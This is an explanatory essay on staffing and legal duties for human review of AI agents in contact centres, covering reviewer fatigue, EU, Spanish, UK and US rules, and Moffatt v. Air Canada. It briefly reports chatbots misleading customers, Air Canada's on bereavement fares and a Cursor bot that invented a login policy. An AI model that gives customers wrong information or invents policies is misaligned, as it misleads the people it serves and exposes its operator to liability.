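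In a TechRadar opinion piece, the chief executive of HGS EMEA, part of an outsourcing company, calls the strain of constantly checking automated output a "vigilance tax". He argues that empathy is among the first things to suffer when employees are busy managing AI tools. This is plausible, but his strongest evidence comes from outside contact centres, such as a 2016 study in which doctors spent nearly two hours on screen and desk work for every hour with patients. He also has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company earns money from human customer service.

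He recommends using AI to score every call and chat, whereas contact centres traditionally audited only a few. That could uncover mistakes that a small sample misses, but it also puts operators under constant observation while they supervise the AI. If operators get lower scores when they take over conversations with customers who are already furious, they have a reason to avoid such cases.

Operators also lose practice with ordinary cases, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. To keep them in practice, a company can send each operator a few of these cases. Two eight-minute cases per shift would take about 3% of an eight-hour day, which seems little time to spend on remembering what a normal double charge looks like.

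Spreading reviews among more people may reduce approval fatigue. If five reviewers share 120 requests an hour, each handles 24 an hour, or 192 in an eight-hour shift. That is close to the 200-request shift in the earlier example, where reviewers began to miss more errors after the first 50. So a team that is large enough to keep waits short can still be too small for its reviewers to stay attentive throughout a shift.

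If the company limits each person to 50 reviews per shift, it needs 20 people to cover the 960 requests. Each is on review duty for about two hours, including the waits between requests, and can serve customers for the rest of the day. The total reviewing time stays the same, but the company has to train and authorise four times as many people. The limit of 50 is only an assumption, and the company would have to test whether such short stints keep reviewers attentive.

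Klarna offered its freelancers at least 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour, so they would also be paid for quiet periods. If a company paid per review instead, the five reviewers in the example would earn nothing for the 24 minutes of each hour they spend waiting for requests, even though this idle time keeps customers' waits short.

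## What the law requires and who is responsible

A company cannot decide on cost alone how many operators and reviewers it needs, because the law sometimes entitles customers to a person's involvement. People often use "human oversight" for three different duties. Suppose the AI agent refuses Ms Varga's refund. Under a duty of access, the company has to let her talk to an operator, who may repeat the refusal. Under a duty of review, someone has to look at the refusal again and be able to reverse it, perhaps without talking to her. Under a duty of prior approval, the AI agent could not have refused or paid the refund until a person agreed.

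None of the laws and proposals below requires a person to approve an ordinary refund, cancellation or account change in advance. Some come close to requiring it for decisions with more serious consequences.

| Rule | Main duty | Approval beforehand? | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Act 10/2025 | Access | No | In force, but companies have until late December to adapt |
| EU, Directive 2023/2673 | Access, for financial services sold at a distance | No | National rules due to apply since 19 June |
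| US, Keep Call Centers in America Act | Access | No | Bill, not law |
| US, FCC proposal | Access to an operator in the United States | No | Proposal |
| EU, Article 22 of the GDPR | Review | For some significant decisions | In force |
| UK, Articles 22A–22D of the UK GDPR | Review | For some decisions that use sensitive data | In force |
| EU, Article 14 of the AI Act | Ability to monitor and override high-risk AI | Only for one kind of biometric system | Applies from December 2027 |

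### The right to reach a person

Spain has the most detailed of these rules, in its Customer Service Act. Companies have to adapt by 28 December 2026 according to one law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Publication of the Customer Service Act* (2025), or by 27 December according to another, Clifford Chance's *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026). The Act covers providers of basic services such as water, energy and passenger transport, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 employees, more than €50 million in turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. Banks and telecoms companies follow their own sector's rules first.

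These companies may not rely solely on answering machines or similar devices, which presumably include AI agents that answer the telephone. Callers can choose to speak to a person at the main menu or at any later point. They can also ask for a supervisor, who must help during the same call or, if a transfer would take more than three minutes, contact them later the same working day.

The standard for waiting times is harder to interpret. Both firms describe it as 95% of requests for a person being met within three minutes "on average", which mixes a target for the average wait with a target for 95% of callers. The takeovers in the previous section kept almost 27 operators busy. By the same queueing formula, 29 operators would bring the average wait below three minutes, but reaching 95% of callers within that time would take 32.

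The company would have to answer Ms Varga's complaint about a double charge within five days, compared with 15 working days for most other complaints. If it refused her, it would have to give specific reasons. An AI agent could meet both requirements without a person. The Act also generally stops a company from cutting off a continuing service over a disputed matter until it has answered the complaint. A reviewer's approval would not make such a disconnection lawful, so the software should block it outright.

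Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as a loan taken out online. If the seller uses online tools such as a chatbot, the customer can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. This helps a customer who does not understand the loan, but it does not require anyone at the company to approve the loan. For online contracts that carry a right of withdrawal, the directive also requires a function that lets the customer withdraw and confirm the withdrawal. The customer's confirmation has legal effect, and the company cannot make it depend on a reviewer's approval.

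In the United States, a general federal right to speak to a person is still only a proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) would require businesses that use AI in customer service to disclose this at the start of each conversation. They would also have to transfer customers to a human operator in the United States "immediately" if they ask, though the bill does not define that word. Companies would certify each year whether they had complied, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules. In June 2026, the tracking site wtfvote.us' *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) listed the bill's latest action as its referral to a Senate committee in July 2025.

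The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, published a narrower proposal in March 2026. Its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking in CG Docket No. 26-52* (2026) mainly concerns overseas call centres that serve customers of telephone, cable, satellite television and related internet services. The proposal would let customers ask for a transfer to a US centre, and would require providers to handle transactions involving passwords or bank details at US centres. The FCC also asks whether to limit the share of calls that overseas centres handle, for example to 30%.

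That last rule would affect changes to a payout account, but it concerns where the work is done, not whether a person approves it. The FCC also states that it is not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically. The reply comment period ended on 22 June, according to *FCC Proposes Sweeping New "Call Center Onshoring" Rules* (Marashlian, 2026). No final rule appears to have followed by early October.

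### Objections to a universal right to a person

Much of the industry's criticism concerns the Senate bill. Charlie Mitchell (2025), in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support*, reports that analysts doubt anyone could enforce it. One of them, Liz Miller, received four calls that seemed to come from her part of Los Angeles, but she traced them through a town in Kansas to the Philippines. A company could disguise the origin of its calls in the same way to claim that its operators were in the United States.

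This objection is strong against rules about where operators work but weaker against a right to reach a person, because an inspector can phone a company, ask for a person and time the wait. A convincing synthetic voice might make that test harder, so the inspector may also need the company's staffing records. Spain puts the burden of proof on the company, so companies there have reason to keep such records.

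The analysts also expect longer queues and higher costs, which companies may pass on to customers. The increase in waiting time depends on how many customers ask for a person. In one of the field tests described earlier, customers did so in 11.7% of conversations with the AI agent. At 2,000 contacts an hour and eight minutes each, these requests would keep about 31 operators busy, compared with 267 if operators handled every contact. More customers might ask if the AI agent had to announce the option at the start, as the bill requires.

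The bill's rules on AI apply to companies of any size, so a two-person online shop with a chatbot would need someone ready to take over immediately. Small companies would find this hardest. Spain's rules are easier to comply with because they have size limits and a three-minute standard. A law could also let small companies offer a callback instead.

Without a right to reach a person, customers whom the AI agent fails lose time and are left with unsolved problems. Mitchell quotes analyst Justin Robbins saying that most businesses he talks to see AI as a way to augment human capacity rather than as full automation. If so, giving customers this right should cost those businesses relatively little.

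Zeus Kerravala, another of the analysts, thinks the market will solve the problem. He says some online banks started without live staff and added them later because customers wanted them. Market pressure can work when customers can leave, but it is less likely to help a household that cannot choose its water company, or Ms Varga, who has already paid.

Another objection is that the rules could increase automation. Smart Customer Service's *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative* quotes Sharath Narayana, whose company sells speech AI, arguing that higher labour costs will push companies towards AI. He has a commercial interest, but the FCC's proposal would raise the cost of human agents without restricting AI. Automation would be less effective as a way around the Senate bill, because a company that automated its service would still have to provide a person on request.

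Mitchell also points out that the bill does little about "customer sludge", the obstacles some companies put in the way of cancelling a subscription. A human operator with a retention target can obstruct a customer as effectively as a chatbot, so a simple online way to cancel may help more than a right to talk to someone.

### Review after an automated decision

Reaching an operator does little for a customer if the operator cannot change anything. Data protection law addresses this problem only for decisions with serious effects. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way.

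*Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions. A company may automate such a decision if the customer explicitly consents, if a contract makes it necessary, or if the law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the customer must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a person to intervene.

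Most contact-centre actions probably fall below the Article 22 threshold. Under EU guidelines, cancelling a contract has a legal effect, and a decision about eligibility for credit can affect someone significantly. Refusing Ms Varga €240 is less clear. She keeps her legal claim and can still dispute the charge with her bank, but the sum may matter a great deal if she cannot pay her rent. Closing her account on suspicion of fraud would be more likely to qualify.

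The UK has loosened the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 in the UK version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), with Articles 22A to 22D. The official text of late January 2026 still marked the new articles as not in force. By September, Eduverse's reference page *Automated individual decision-making* listed the old article as repealed in the UK.

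A company in the UK can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, if it tells customers about each decision and lets them respond, get human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, says the reviewer needs the facts that the system used, any new evidence from the customer, and the authority to change the result. The company should record how the case was reviewed. It has one month to act on the request and up to two more for complex cases, so a customer who has lost access to an account could wait three months if the case is complex.

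The audits and random samples described earlier do not satisfy this duty. The ICO explains that customers request human intervention after learning of a decision, whereas the company chooses which cases to spot-check. The ICO also advises companies to track the results of the reviews customers request, since frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the automated system. A low reversal rate, like a low edit rate, is harder to interpret.

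### When a person has to be involved beforehand

Article 22 comes closest to requiring approval in advance. If a decision is significant and none of the three exceptions applies, a company in the EU must have a person play a real part in making it. Even when an exception applies, software can decide alone using health or other sensitive data only with the customer's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. For example, a telephone company would need one of these before its AI agent could decide from a customer's medical details, with no person involved, whether to cut off the line that her alarm depends on.

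Having a person click "approve" is not enough to count as meaningful human involvement. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection regulator, quotes the EU guidelines' warning that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator (AEPD), adds that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. It also advises companies to record at what stage the person takes part.

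A software recommendation can sometimes count as the decision. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores for lenders, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By analogy, a contact centre whose reviewers accept every proposed account closure without looking at the evidence may still be making automated decisions, though a high approval rate alone would not prove this.

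EDPS (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the regulator for EU institutions, distinguishes meaningful oversight from effective oversight. Oversight is meaningful if the person is actively involved and in a position to improve decisions, and effective if it prevents harm or makes decisions better. Most of the legal tests above concern whether oversight is meaningful, so a company could satisfy them and still have a high miss rate.

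If a person is meaningfully involved before a decision is made, the customer also loses the right to human intervention afterwards. That right covers only solely automated decisions, and the ICO notes that a decision with meaningful human involvement is not solely automated, even if it has significant effects. If a reviewer had properly considered Ms Varga's case before the company closed her account, she could still complain, but she could not use this right to demand a review by a second person. A company that adds an approval gate should therefore still keep an appeal route.

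Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, override their output and stop them. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains that the people assigned to oversee a system need competence, training and authority. Overseers do not have to approve each decision in advance. The table shows how the Act would probably treat some contact-centre uses.

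| Use of AI | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Answering questions, making refunds or cancelling orders | Not high-risk |
| Assessing whether a consumer can have credit | High-risk |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for life or health insurance | High-risk |
| Deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits | High-risk |
| Sorting emergency calls by urgency | High-risk |
| Detecting a caller's anger from her voice | High-risk |
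| Detecting a customer's anger from typed words | Probably not high-risk |
| Scoring operators' performance | High-risk |
| Detecting operators' emotions from their voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |

The two rows on customers' anger differ because the Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, which includes the voice but probably not the content of a message. A company could therefore face stricter rules if it moves the same escalation trigger from chat to telephone. The row on scoring operators covers the kind of automated monitoring discussed in the previous section.

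The Act requires prior confirmation in one case. At least two people generally have to separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before a company acts on it. This rule doesn't cover checking a caller's voice against her own stored recording, but it might cover comparing every caller's voice with those of suspected fraudsters.

According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to the uses in the table. Older briefings give the previous date, August 2026. The ban on detecting workers' emotions already applies.

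### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Laws on oversight do not settle who pays when an AI system gives a customer wrong information. The best-known case began in November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the chatbot linked to a page stating that the airline would not grant the reduction after travel.

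Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within the 90 days and was refused. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay the difference. Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

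The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot. In February 2024 it awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

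The decision has limited weight as a precedent because it does not bind courts, or even other members of the same tribunal, and the claim was small. Air Canada supplied little evidence and did not explain how the chatbot worked, so the decision does not address language models specifically. The case also concerned wrong information, not an AI agent that moved money. Even so, other courts may well find the reasoning persuasive, because the tribunal treated the chatbot like any other way a company communicates with customers. By the same logic, Cursor would have been responsible for the login policy that its bot invented.

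The award compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot, which limits what the case would mean for Ms Varga. If the AI agent promised her €240 for a hold that the bank then released, she would have lost nothing. She might have a claim if she had spent money because of the promise.

Air Canada would still have been responsible if an employee had read and approved the chatbot's answer, because the company would have given the customer the same wrong information. Approval could help a company show that it took reasonable care, but only if reviewers actually checked the answers. Records showing that reviewers approved hundreds of answers within seconds might help the customer instead.

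### Whom to blame for an approved mistake

The company usually owes the customer compensation for a mistake, but that does not settle who inside the company should answer for it. The ethical argument for sign-off is that a decision that can seriously harm someone should always have a person responsible for it who could have decided otherwise. An AI agent cannot regret a decision, lose its job or take responsibility for its reasons. A reviewer can explain why she refused a refund, and knowing that she may have to gives her a reason to be careful. The customer also learns that somebody considered their case.

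The last condition is often missing. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the possible result. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame in a similar way, despite having had little control, and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

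A reviewer in a contact centre fits this description well. She may be among the lowest-paid people involved, but her name is on the refund. Someone else chose the AI agent, designed her screen, set the value limit and decided how many requests she would get. If she approves a payment to a thief after 190 other requests, her manager can point to the record and say that a human checked it. The company may still repay the customer but warn or fire the reviewer.

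Formal authority to override a system does not ensure that people will use it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm's summary, describes advisors who were allowed to override a system's classifications but often did not because of heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed were also reluctant to override systems.

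Defenders of sign-off can reply that these are faults of bad reviewing jobs, and that a reviewer who can really refuse is answerable in a way that no software is. That seems right, but a company must then create good reviewing jobs before it can fairly hold anyone in them responsible. The case for sign-off is also weaker in companies that will not pay for such jobs. Those companies would do better to block the payment or state honestly that the decision was automated than to attach a reviewer's name, because the customer would then at least know which rights she had.

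People can also be held responsible for their own choices. If the screen showed that Ms Varga's second charge was still pending and the reviewer approved the refund anyway, the reviewer should explain why. If the screen left out the charge's status, whoever designed it should explain the omission. A manager who set a target of 20 seconds per review should answer for the errors it made likely, and the executive who approved the value limit should answer for the losses below it. None of this reduces what the company owes the customer.

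An approval record should show the evidence, the decision, how many requests were waiting, what time target applied and who set the rule. An investigator could then distinguish a reviewer who ignored a pending charge from one who had 20 seconds and no way to see it.
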